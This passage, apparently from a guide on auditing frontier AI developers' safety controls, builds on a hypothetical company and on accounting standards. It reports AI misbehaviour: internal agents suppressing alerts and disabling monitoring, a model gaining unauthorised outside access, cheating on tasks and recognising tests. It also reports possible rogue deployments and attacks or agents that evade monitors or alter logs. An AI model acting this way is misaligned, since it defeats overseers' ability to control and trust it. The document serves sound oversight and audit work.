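The figure must be between 75 and 95 percent. Even 95 percent is less comforting than it looks, because in the other 5 percent of cases she would be wrong about every control at once.

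A report on the whole company would need many more claims. If the assessor is 95 percent sure of each of 20 claims, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is about 36 percent. To guarantee at least a 95 percent chance that all 20 are true, however the errors are related, the assessor would have to be 99.75 percent sure of each one.

For claims that she can test by sampling, higher confidence takes surprisingly little extra testing. She needs 59 flagged sessions without a failure to be 95 percent confident that reviewers fail in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, and 117 to be 99.75 percent confident. Roughly doubling the sample therefore cuts the chance of wrongly passing a bad control from one in 20 to one in 400.

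But she can't use a larger sample to settle whether Larch's capability tests missed a dangerous ability, because that is a judgement about how well the testers searched. If she is only 70 percent sure that the tests didn't miss one, she can't be more than 70 percent sure that all the claims hold, even if she reads every session in the log. Extra work should therefore go to the weakest claim, although it is usually easier to collect evidence for a claim that is already well supported.

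### When safeguards fail together

Related errors can raise the chance that every claim in a set is true, but related failures weaken a set of safeguards. Suppose an attack must get past three safeguards to succeed, and each safeguard misses 100 of every 1,000 attacks. About one attack in 1,000 gets past all three if the misses are independent, but 100 do if all three safeguards miss the same attacks.

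Most real systems probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a small shared weakness can let many more attacks through. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 attacks use a disguise that none of the safeguards recognises, and each safeguard's other 80 misses fall independently among the remaining 980. All 20 disguised attacks get through, while the others add about half an attack on average. The total is about 20 times what the company would expect if it assumed that the safeguards failed independently.

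If engineers then halved every safeguard's other misses, each safeguard would miss 60 attacks instead of 100. That would look like excellent progress in three separate reports, but 20 attacks would still get through, so the company would have done better to work on detecting the disguise.

One likely source of shared failure at AI companies is using the same model family behind several safeguards. If Larch built its classifier and monitor on Larch 3, a disguised attack that fools one may well fool the other. If the assessor also uses Larch 3 to read the transcripts, she could miss the same attacks. Larch could build the monitor on another developer's model, but that would cost more, and Larch would have to either send sensitive sessions to a competitor or run the competitor's model in-house. Models from different developers may still share weaknesses, since many learn from similar data.

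A single logging system is another shared cause of failure. Larch's monitor looks for attacks in the log, the response team reconstructs them from it, and the assessor draws her samples from it. Anyone who can alter the log could defeat all three. OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring suggests this is a practical concern.

Deadlines can also weaken several controls at once. In the week before a launch, the people who test capabilities, attack the classifier and prepare the committee's papers are all in a hurry. Each group may skip a check because it assumes the others are doing theirs properly. Five recent dates in a row on the map could therefore be a sign that the checks were rushed.

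The assessor can look for shared causes by listing what each control depends on (the model, the log, the login system, the on-call team) and circling anything that appears more than once. She can then run the 14 attacks that got past Larch's monitor against the classifier. If the classifier misses several, the two safeguards share a weakness. If it stops all 14, she can be 95 percent confident only that it misses fewer than about one in five attacks of that kind. That is far from proof that the safeguards fail independently, so the board should plan on the more pessimistic figure until she has run many more attacks.

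### One grave weakness can decide the opinion

Someone still has to draw an overall conclusion from a mixture of good and bad findings. Averaging them would be a poor method. If four of Larch's controls work and one fails badly, a score of 80 percent would be misleading, because an attacker needs only the one that fails.

Financial auditors don't average their findings either. Under the PCAOB standard, a company's controls over financial reporting cannot be considered effective if they have even one material weakness. The auditor judges the severity of each deficiency by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect an error in the accounts, and by how large the error could be. She doesn't have to put a number on the probability. A weakness can be material even if no error has occurred, so a company with accurate accounts can still receive an adverse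 opinion on its controls.

The auditor also considers how deficiencies combine. Suppose Larch's monitor is weak against attacks that use several accounts, and its response team closes only the account named in the alert. Each fault might seem moderate by itself, but together they let an attacker with ten accounts lose one and keep using the other nine.

Another control can compensate for a deficiency if it is precise enough to catch what the weak control misses. The classifier might compensate for poor monitoring of Larch 3, depending on how it handles the 14 attacks. Larch 4 has no classifier, and incident response can't compensate because the team usually acts only after the monitor raises a flag. Poor monitoring is therefore a material weakness for Larch 4.

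The rule suits catastrophic risk because it prevents a company from hiding one terrible result behind many good ones, and because it treats a near miss as evidence about the controls instead of proof that they worked. The thresholds in California's definition of catastrophic risk could be a starting point for judging magnitude.

Some features of financial auditing would need to change. The standard requires assurance that would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs", but a catastrophe at Larch would mostly harm people who never agreed to the risk. A company can also correct false accounts later, but it can't undo a mass casualty attack. The assessor should therefore treat a failure as material at a much lower probability than a financial auditor would.

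A financial auditor's opinion on controls also applies to a single date, usually the end of the company's year. A company that repairs a weakness in time can get a clean opinion even if the weakness lasted for months. That makes some sense for year-end accounts, but an attacker could have used Larch's weakness in any of those months. An assessor of catastrophic risk should report on the whole period and list weaknesses the company has since repaired.

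The most serious objection is that every frontier developer might fail. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, so an honest assessor may find a material weakness in that area at every company. If all of them received the same adverse opinion each year, directors would stop paying attention and managers would have less reason to improve anything else.

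The better solution is to apply the rule to each major risk separately and withhold a favourable company-wide conclusion while the controls for any of those risks have a material weakness. Larch's board could then learn that the company's controls are effective against biological misuse, ineffective against cyber misuse of Larch 4, and unproven against loss of control. The directors would know what to fix, and nobody could advertise the company as safe overall.

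### What banks' experience with risk data suggests

To combine findings quickly, a company also needs records that can be matched with one another. The financial crisis that began in 2007 showed that many banks didn't have them. A bank might lend to the same borrower through several subsidiaries, each with its own computer system and its own spelling of the borrower's name, and be unable to say how much it stood to lose in total.

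In January 2013 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, published principles for gathering and reporting risk data, known as BCBS 239. Eleven of the 14 principles apply to banks and three to their supervisors, and the banks had three years to comply (Kutler, 2026, *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*). The principles cover governance, computer systems, and whether risk data and reports are accurate, complete, timely, clear and adaptable to new questions.

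The banks missed the deadline by a wide margin. In early 2017, the trade publication A-Team Insight reported that only one of the largest banks complied fully. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), the most recent progress review with a count, used data from June 2022. Supervisors judged that two of 31 large banks complied with every principle, and that there was no principle all the banks fully complied with.

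The count makes the banks look somewhat worse than they were. Most had reached "largely compliant" or better across the principles, meaning they needed only minor work. Some scores may also have fallen partly because supervisors in some countries inspected banks more closely. Even so, the average score rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022, on a scale from 1 to 4, according to a calculation by the accounting firm PwC that Kutler reproduces.

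The Basel Committee found that many banks relied on old, fragmented computer systems and on staff who assembled figures by hand. Several lacked common definitions or couldn't trace a figure in the final report back to its source. Their repair programmes were often too small and underfunded, partly because boards and senior managers gave them too little attention. Supervisors mostly responded with letters and demands for independent reviews, and very rarely used stronger measures such as restricting payments to shareholders.

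Banks also tended to rate themselves more favourably than their supervisors did. Some considered themselves fully compliant for years while still running long programmes to repair their data. A developer's assessment of its own risk reporting probably deserves similar caution.

The problem persists in the euro area, where large banks' average score for risk data did not improve in 2025, according to the European Central Bank (ECB)'s *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* (2025). Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*, reported in November on the ECB's latest review, which again found that poor data, weak systems and too much manual work were hindering risk management.

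Frontier developers are younger than most large banks and have fewer old systems to replace, but they change their products faster. They also have no common unit for a jailbreak, a missed alert and a committee's doubtful decision, whereas a bank can express most of its exposures in money. Most of these banks had not finished their work on company-wide reporting after ten years, so it would be optimistic to expect developers to finish theirs in one.

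They can still copy the easiest parts. Larch should give every model, version and control one name that all teams use, and appoint an owner for each figure in the board's papers who can trace it to the original record. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) notes that some banks still struggle to answer unusual questions during a crisis, and suggests practising in calm times. Larch should do this too. Its committee could ask for a list of every place where Larch 4 is running, what each copy can reach and who last tested its safeguards. If the answer takes three weeks, Larch would probably struggle to cope with a real escape.

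### What the board should receive

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. Directors also need to see what remains in dispute, what nobody has tested and what they have to decide. The front page of Larch's report for September might contain the following:

| Part | What Larch's directors would read |
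|---|---|
| Claims | The claim about deployment decisions held. The claim about monitoring failed. The other three held only for the versions and routes that assessors tested. |
| Coverage | Seven of 14 combinations of route and control have a current, independent finding. Nobody has assessed protection against theft of the weights. |
| Exceptions | The monitor caught 26 of 40 staged attacks, or 65 percent, against a claim of at least 90 percent. Most of the missed attacks used several accounts. This is a material weakness for Larch 4, which has no classifier. |
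| Disagreements | The engineer's team leader thinks her attacks were unrealistic, and she disagrees. Outside specialists could design a new set to settle it. |
| Untested assumptions | The classifier and monitor don't miss the same attacks. Nobody can alter the log that both use. Reviewers confirm suspicious cases quickly. |
| Decisions required | Whether to block wider internal use of Larch 4 until the monitor passes a new test. Whether to pay for tests of the looser filters and of attacks through staff logins, and by what date. |

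The chief audit executive should write this page and send it directly to the committee, with the assessor's own conclusion attached. Managers should be able to correct factual errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and to add a reply, but not to change the conclusions. If the engineer's team leader supplies new evidence, the executive can add it to the account of the disagreement without changing the 65 percent.

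Report writers will be most tempted to leave out the untested assumptions, because a long list can look like an admission of poor work. An empty list should worry directors more, because every report on a company this complicated depends on something that nobody has checked. Directors who know what it is can ask for a test.

The PCAOB standard requires auditors to report every material weakness in writing to management and the audit committee before issuing their audit report. Auditors who think the committee itself is failing to oversee the company's reporting must tell the full board. Larch should adopt both rules so that the September page is never the first notice of a grave problem.

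For each decision, the page should list the person who will carry it out, the deadline, and what will happen if the committee doesn't decide. At Larch, if the directors run out of time or can't agree, Larch 4 should stay available only to its current users.

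## Choose the level of assurance and word the opinion

Larch's chief audit executive has the findings on one page. The outside assessor's conclusion goes with that page, and people are likely to quote the conclusion alone. Before writing it, the assessor has to decide how sure she can sound and how long readers should rely on it.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants who give opinions on something other than past financial accounts usually work under *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)*, issued by the IAASB, the board that sets international auditing standards. ISAE 3000 offers two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assessor does enough work to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and words the conclusion positively. For limited assurance, she does less work, accepts a higher risk of being wrong, and reports only whether anything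 she found suggests that the claim is false.

Take Larch's claim that a trained person reviewed every monitoring flag within an hour.

| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Where she looks | Where the claim is most likely to be wrong, such as nights and holidays | Every way in which the claim could be seriously wrong |
| Typical work | Interviews on-call staff, reads monthly response times and asks about odd figures | Compares the times for all 4,200 flags, checks who could alter the log and reads a random sample of sessions |
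| Wording | "Nothing came to our attention to suggest that reviewers missed the one-hour limit." | "In our opinion, trained staff reviewed every flag within an hour." |

If something looks wrong during limited assurance work, the practitioner has to keep investigating until she can decide whether the claim is false.

Readers easily mistake a limited assurance conclusion for a finding that nothing is wrong. Limited assurance ranges from slightly useful to just below reasonable assurance, so an assessor could sign the same conclusion after a few days of interviews or two months of testing. ISAE 3000 therefore requires the assessor to summarise the work and to say that it was less than reasonable assurance would need. A director should read that summary before the conclusion.

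Limited assurance, like reasonable assurance, requires a claim that can be tested. The IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), which concerns a related standard, explains that both levels need suitable criteria and a reasonable expectation of getting the evidence. This is a problem for AI because, as Cotra points out, developers don't usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. An assessor probably can't give either level of assurance on "the risk of losing control of Larch 4 is low", but she could give it on narrower claims about what Larch 4 can reach and who can shut it down.

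An accounting firm would need outside cyber specialists for much of this work. For engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026, amendments from the IAASB (2026) align ISAE 3000 with new ethics rules on outside experts. Under those rules, an accountant can't use an expert's work if she finds that the expert lacks competence or objectivity.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The levels in ISAE 3000 describe the strength of one conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe the depth of a whole audit, especially how much the auditors have to trust the company.

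| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Can it rule out deception by the company? | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Private capability tests, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | No. Auditors take the company's statements largely at face value | Achievable |
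| AAL-2 | Months at least | Partial access to internals, samples of training logs, decision records, past incidents, staff in several departments | Rerunning some of the company's tests, long red-teaming, checking that the audited model is the deployed one | No. Auditors can find negligence and cherry-picked results, but assume that nobody is actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
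| AAL-3 | Several years | Everything, including all models and relevant internal messages | Continuous monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen, accounting for computing power | Mostly. Very sophisticated deception could still succeed | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, plus tamper-evident logs and the hardware itself | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, attacks on the verification system | Yes, apart from entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

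The researchers recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They suggest that "leading" could, for example, mean any company that has built a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. They consider AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible. Both dates in the table assume large investments starting soon after the researchers wrote.

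One highly uncertain guess is that an AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Companies the size of OpenAI or Anthropic can afford any of these. The shortage of qualified assessors and worries about protecting secrets are much larger obstacles than cost.

AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues call "limited assurance", is not equivalent to limited assurance under ISAE 3000. They acknowledge that such short engagements would not count as audits under some other professions' standards. AAL-1 auditors also rely heavily on managers' written statements, whereas an accountant can't base a conclusion only on them.

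Directors hire an assessor partly in case their own managers are misleading them, and an AAL-2 opinion does not fully address that risk. Internal audit can fill some of the gap, because a chief audit executive with permanent access to Larch's logs is more likely than a visiting assessor to notice that someone has altered them.

### Where 2026 practice falls

Most outside assessment in 2026 fits AAL-1, with some work below it and a few narrow projects that had the access of AAL-2.

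The "relatively lightweight" review that Jurkovic and colleagues wrote in October from a single document falls below AAL-1, which includes testing a system.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* is a better match for AAL-1, and goes beyond what that level requires by assessing companies instead of one product. METR examined internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents that run without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them very hard to stop. However, any participant could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information, so readers can't know whether another company did. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

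A pilot at OpenAI went deeper for a shorter time, giving assessors AAL-2 access to one control, the company's monitoring system. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August, with access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found ways around the monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the assessors had not verified the patches. OpenAI received 61 pages and the public got a broad summary, and the assessors had no right to disclose redactions.

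METR's eleven-week study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic probably came closest to AAL-2 in duration and access, but a board can't tell from the findings whether Anthropic's controls work.

The embedded projects could go further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators alongside METR. To reach AAL-2 for the whole company, somebody would have to rerun a sample of Anthropic's own tests, confirm which models are in use, and compare release decisions with the rules. Krell, the security specialist who doubted that six people could audit a frontier laboratory, told Global Security Mag that auditors in large security audits find real problems in the areas they have time to reach. An assessor who gives an AAL-2 opinion assumes that the areas not reached are similar, and should state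 that assumption.

### Four kinds of opinion

An unqualified opinion, which ISAE 3000 calls "unmodified", means the claim holds in every respect that matters. When the assessor can't give one, the opinion she gives instead depends on whether she found the claim wrong or couldn't tell whether it was right, and on how much of the claim the problem affects.

| | The problem affects part of the claim | The problem undermines the claim as a whole |
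|---|---|---|
| She found that the claim is wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| She couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer |

Suppose Larch claims that its safety committee approved all 18 versions before use. If the records show one late approval for a minor version, the assessor can give a qualified opinion, which states that the claim holds except in that case. If staff routinely used models first and collected signatures afterwards, she should give an adverse opinion. If Larch has lost the usage logs, she can't tell when anyone started using a model, so she should disclaim, which means giving no conclusion and explaining why.

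Whether an opinion should be qualified or adverse is a matter of judgement, and managers will argue for "qualified". The rule that one material weakness prevents a favourable opinion on controls leaves less room for argument, which is another reason to adopt it.

A company that expects an adverse opinion may prefer to withhold evidence and receive a disclaimer, which sounds neutral. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. This would discourage tactical refusals, though the assessor must be able to distinguish them from refusals based on real security concerns. ISAE 3000 also bars a client from switching from reasonable to limited assurance merely because the evidence for the stronger conclusion is unavailable.

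Standard wording helps readers compare opinions, but it can also become boilerplate that they skip. The Accountant, a trade publication, reports that the IAASB has issued sample sustainability reports with a qualified conclusion, an adverse conclusion and a disclaimer, and one that combines limited and reasonable assurance. IAASB staff explain in *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) that they considered the risk of encouraging boilerplate when deciding how much sample wording to supply. An assessor of an AI company could use the same four types of opinion but write the reasons afresh for each report.

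### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best published examples of how to word a mixed conclusion about catastrophic AI risk. METR (2025) wrote the first in October 2025, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

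METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concerns a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR spent about three weeks on the review in February and March, reading an unredacted version of Anthropic's report and asking more than two dozen follow-up questions. For each major claim, METR judged separately whether Anthropic had presented the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed.

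| Anthropic's claim | METR's verdict |
|---|---|
| The risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible | Agree, with significant issues in the reasoning |
| The risk is also low for similar models in the near future | Mostly agree, with significant issues in the reasoning |
| Each of eight routes to sabotage contributes little risk | Agree on five, mostly agree on three |
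| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests | Uncertain |

In accounting terms, the first verdict resembles an unqualified opinion and the last resembles a disclaimer. But the claims are connected, because clean test results mean much less if the model could have hidden its goals. METR suspected the model could often recognise artificial test scenarios, and knew of mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed, including cheating on some of METR's tasks.

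METR said it agreed anyway partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident, and that it would have been less confident otherwise. A reader who gives that fact less weight can therefore reach a more cautious conclusion.

Some of the evidence remained private. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic redacted from the public report and judged that publishing them would not have told the public much more about the risk. It also dropped or softened some criticisms because of information in private messages, and marked where it had done so. The public can see that METR was satisfied on those points but can't always check why. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review.

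In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but did not agree that Anthropic's report had established this.

The report's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest answer available was a chance below 50 percent, so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a 40 percent chance. Five people initially gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up only with them. It then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR instead relied on its own tests and on months of public use.

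Summarising this review as "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would be truthful, but it would leave out the finding most useful to directors, which is that the company reached a probably correct conclusion by a method that might fail next time.

METR published two versions of the review, one for the report as it first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the first. Other assessors should do the same, because a reader who sees only the corrected version can't tell how many errors the company made before outsiders looked.

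The later reviews vary in depth but are carefully worded. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that the October review questioned Anthropic's method but affirmed that the risk was low. In November, METR used the phrases "July 15th models" and "at the time" to tie its conclusions to a date. It had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and concluded that the public one "overall understates" how much research was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. By then METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended heavily on redacted information.

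None of these reviews is assurance under ISAE 3000, because METR and Anthropic had no agreed criteria for "very low". Different readers might take it to mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

### How an opinion goes out of date

A sound opinion about January to June will always be true of that period, but readers use it to judge the company today. That use becomes less justified as the company changes or new facts about the period appear.

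New facts can take a long time to surface. In August 2026 Anthropic found that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, during a cybersecurity test that its partner had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the set containing this incident. A later search of about 481 million found nothing else as serious.

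METR had written its sabotage review in March. The incident weakens the inference from "no known incidents", but it doesn't refute the review, because METR was referring to public use of the finished model. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes a similar surprise, in which Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its classifiers and then revised one of its earlier ratings for chemical and biological weapons.

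Under ISAE 3000, an assessor doesn't have to keep testing after she signs, but she must respond if she learns of something that might have changed her conclusion. Larch's contract should therefore require the company to tell her if it discovers anything of that kind. METR (2026) made a similar promise about the sabotage review, saying it would publish an update if changes to Anthropic's final text materially affected METR's opinion.

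### How often to audit

Gomez and colleagues estimate that major releases come roughly 110 days apart, which makes a yearly audit of models inadequate. If Larch released models at that pace and the audit fell on a random date, the tested model would be replaced after 55 days on average, so the results would describe Larch's newest model for only about 15 percent of the year. With quarterly audits, each new model would wait about 45 days for its test, and the results would describe the newest model nearly 60 percent of the time.

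Event-triggered audits could raise that to 100 percent if the assessor tested every version before release. Anthropic already writes some of its own reports in response to events. On 7 April it issued its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, outside its normal cycle of a risk report every three to six months (described by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Three days later it corrected the text to clarify that red-teamers had tested one key component of its monitoring, not the full system. It recorded the change in a dated log. Every assessor's report should have such a log too.

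Event triggers fail if nobody reports the event, and an engineer who connects Larch 4 to a web browser may not think of this as a release. Continuous monitoring can catch such a change within minutes, but it depends on logs that a capable agent might alter, and software can't judge whether the safety committee has become too deferential to the chief executive. A company-wide audit needs all four rhythms, each for the things that change at that speed.

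| Larch's claim | When to check it | Readers should stop relying on the conclusion if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | Before each version goes into use | Larch changes the weights, widens the model's tool access, or allows it more computing power per task than the tests did |
| Output classifier | Automated tests daily; specialist attacks quarterly | Larch loosens a filter, opens a new customer route, or learns of a jailbreak that works reliably |
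| Misuse monitoring | Staged attacks weekly; a full test quarterly | The monitor is down for 24 hours, or covers less than 95 percent of sessions |
| Incident response | Surprise drills twice a year; a review after each serious incident | A new team takes over, or a real case exceeds the four-hour limit |
| Deployment decision | Yearly; a review of every override | Someone uses a version without approval, or the executives' responsibilities change |

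The figures are illustrative, but a person could observe each condition in the last column. People would argue over whether a condition like "Void if the model becomes materially more capable" had been met, but not over "Void if Larch widens the model's tool access", provided that the opinion lists the tools the model had during testing.

Some conditions depend on what happens outside the company. Anthropic listed the assumptions that had to hold for its sabotage assessment to cover later models. METR wanted to add that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, since another company's safeguards might be weaker. That condition could fail without anyone at Anthropic changing a setting, so someone has to check it deliberately.

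Conditions can also be too strict. If every small filter change cancelled the opinion, Larch would rarely have a valid one, and directors would start to ignore the notices. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting to changes. Larch could agree a range within which engineers may adjust a filter, as long as the automated tests still pass. The release system should notify the assessor directly, and everyone who received the opinion should hear when it lapses.

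An adverse opinion should stand until an independent test shows that the company has fixed the problem. If it lapsed like other opinions, Larch could escape it by changing a model slightly or waiting for the expiry date.

### Two opinions on the same evidence

By the end of September, Larch's assessor has the findings on the five controls. She has also checked the engineer's records of all 40 staged attacks and compared every committee approval with the usage logs. Her opinion might read:

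> We assessed Larch's controls against the use of its models for a major cyberattack between January and June. We finished our work on 30 September. We judged Larch's claims against targets that we and outside specialists set before testing. We give an adverse opinion on Larch 4 because its controls were not effective. Larch 4 has no output classifier, and the monitor it depends on missed 14 of 40 attacks that a Larch engineer staged on Larch 3. We checked her records but did not repeat the attacks. For ordinary accounts on Larch 3, we give a qualified conclusion with limited assurance. Except for the same weakness in monitoring, nothing came to our attention to suggest that Larch's claims were wrong. This conclusion excludes the cyber abilities of the version that Larch released in May, which we did not test. We disclaim a conclusion on selected security firms' access to Larch 3, because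 nobody independent tested the looser filters or the monitoring on this route. We give an unqualified opinion, with reasonable assurance, on the approval of new versions. In our opinion, the safety committee approved every version in writing before anyone used it. We did not examine theft of the models' weights, or any risk other than cyber misuse. We assumed that Larch did not set out to deceive us. The adverse opinion stands until an independent assessor has tested a repaired monitor. Readers should not rely on the other conclusions after 31 March, or once Larch changes the weights, widens either model's tool access, loosens a filter, or discovers an incident from the period that we did not know about.

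A less scrupulous assessor could use the same evidence to write this:

> We independently reviewed Larch's safeguards against AI-enabled cyberattacks (a). Our specialists attacked the company's models, and we examined its monitoring, incident response and governance (b). The output classifier met its target of blocking 99 percent of prohibited requests (c). We found no case in which an attacker used a Larch model for a major cyberattack (d). Management has accepted our recommendations to strengthen monitoring (e). Overall, Larch's controls are robust and operating as intended (f).

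Every sentence except the last could be literally true.

| Mark | What a reader would probably think | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The review covered every important safeguard, and still applies | Only seven of 14 combinations of route and control had a current, independent finding, and the opinion has no period, model versions or expiry date |
| (b) | Outside specialists tested everything | They attacked the ordinary classifier, while the monitoring result came from Larch's own engineer |
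| (c) | The classifier protects every model | Nobody independent tested the looser filters, and Larch 4 has no classifier |
| (d) | No such attack happened | A monitor that missed 14 of 40 staged attacks could have missed a real one |
| (e) | The monitoring needs minor improvements | It has a material weakness that Larch has not yet repaired |
| (f) | The assessor has reasonable assurance about all the controls | She has it only for the committee's approvals, and her opinion on Larch 4 is adverse |

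Larch's press office could still make the honest opinion read like the second one by quoting only the paragraph on approvals. The assessor's contract should therefore require Larch to publish all her conclusions together or none of them, and should let her correct the company publicly if it breaks that rule.

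## Work out how much confidence the evidence supports

Larch's assessor could honestly give reasonable assurance that the safety committee approved every version before anyone used it. But a director who reads this finding probably wants to know whether a Larch model is likely to help cause a catastrophe. Getting from the finding to an answer takes two more steps, and the evidence gets much weaker at each one.

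### Three claims that look alike

| Claim | Example at Larch | Evidence the assessor would need |
|---|---|---|
| The controls operated as described | The committee approved every version in writing before use | Approval records compared with usage logs |
| The controls are adequate | The committee would have refused a dangerous version | Mock files, attacks by specialists, and a judgement on whether the capability tests searched hard enough |
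| The chance of catastrophe is low | Nobody will cause a catastrophe with a Larch model next year | All of the above for every route to harm, plus the number and skill of the attackers and the defences they would meet outside Larch |

Evidence that a company operated its controls as described gives little support to the claim that those controls are adequate, because a company can faithfully operate weak controls. Suppose half of all developers have adequate controls, and 90 percent of them operate their controls as described over six months, compared with 75 percent of developers with inadequate controls. If an assessor finds that Larch operated its controls as described, the chance that they are adequate rises only from 50 to about 55 percent.

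A finding that the controls did not operate as described would be more informative. On the same figures, it would lower the chance that they are adequate from 50 to about 29 percent.

The inference from adequate controls to a low chance of catastrophe is just as uncertain, partly because Larch's claims cover only misuse for cyberattacks. The assessor may also be wrong about the controls she did examine, and the chance of such an error can matter more than the risk she calculated.

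Lorenzo Strigini (2025), who studies software reliability, used aircraft to illustrate how mistaken certification affects risk. If 90 percent of newly certified airliner models have at most a one in 10 million chance of an accident per flight, but the other 10 percent have a one in 100 chance, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in 1,000 per flight. Nearly all of that risk comes from the models that the certifiers got wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases in which costly safety assessments were badly mistaken.

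The same calculation applies to Larch. If the assessor is 95 percent sure that the controls hold the yearly risk to one in 10,000, and the risk is one in 100 if she is wrong, the overall risk is about one in 1,700. Cutting the claimed risk tenfold, to one in 100,000, would reduce the overall risk only to about one in 2,000. Halving her doubt, to 2.5 percent, would reduce it to about one in 2,900. Larch would therefore gain more from letting someone try to refute the argument that its controls work than from adding another safeguard to that argument.

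### What years without a catastrophe can show

Managers often support the third claim by pointing out that nothing terrible has happened yet. The assessor can show how little this proves by using the same formula she used to sample monitoring flags, but counting system-years (one AI system in use for one year) instead of sessions.

An assessor who relied only on operating history would need about 30,000 system-years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that catastrophes happen less than once every 10,000 system-years. An industry with 30 such systems would need 1,000 years to build up that history. The target isn't too strict, since 30 systems that only just met it would still cause a catastrophe about once every 330 years.

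Realistic amounts of experience show very little about how likely an incident is. After three years without an incident on one system, we can be 95 percent confident only that the yearly chance of one is below 63 percent. Thirty system-years without an incident lower that limit to about 10 percent.

Developers of self-driving cars have a milder version of the problem. According to *Certified Control* (2021), cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to give 95 percent confidence that they kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. At the time, Waymo claimed to have driven about 20 million miles. A car company can at least collect miles faster by putting more cars on the road.

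An AI company can't do the same by counting its millions of daily conversations as separate trials, because ordinary use, like a random sample of monitoring flags, provides almost no evidence about what a skilled attacker could do.

Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so an assessor can learn more from them. If only one escape in 100 led to a catastrophe, she could show that the one in 10,000 target is met by showing that escapes happen less than once in 100 system-years. That takes about 300 system-years without an escape, instead of 30,000 without a catastrophe. But she would have to justify the one in 100 figure, and nobody has seen enough serious escapes to know it. If Larch instead had 80 small escapes a year, it would meet the target only if each had less than a one in 800,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe.

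### Two papers on the limit of testing

Engineers who put computers in aircraft ran into this limit decades ago. Civil airliners had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how anyone could know that software was that reliable. They began with an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run without failure for a time *t*₀. For this observer, the chance that it will run without failure for a further time *t* is

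*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

After three clean years, the chance of another three is therefore 50 percent. The observer would need to have seen 99 clean years to be 99 percent sure of one more.

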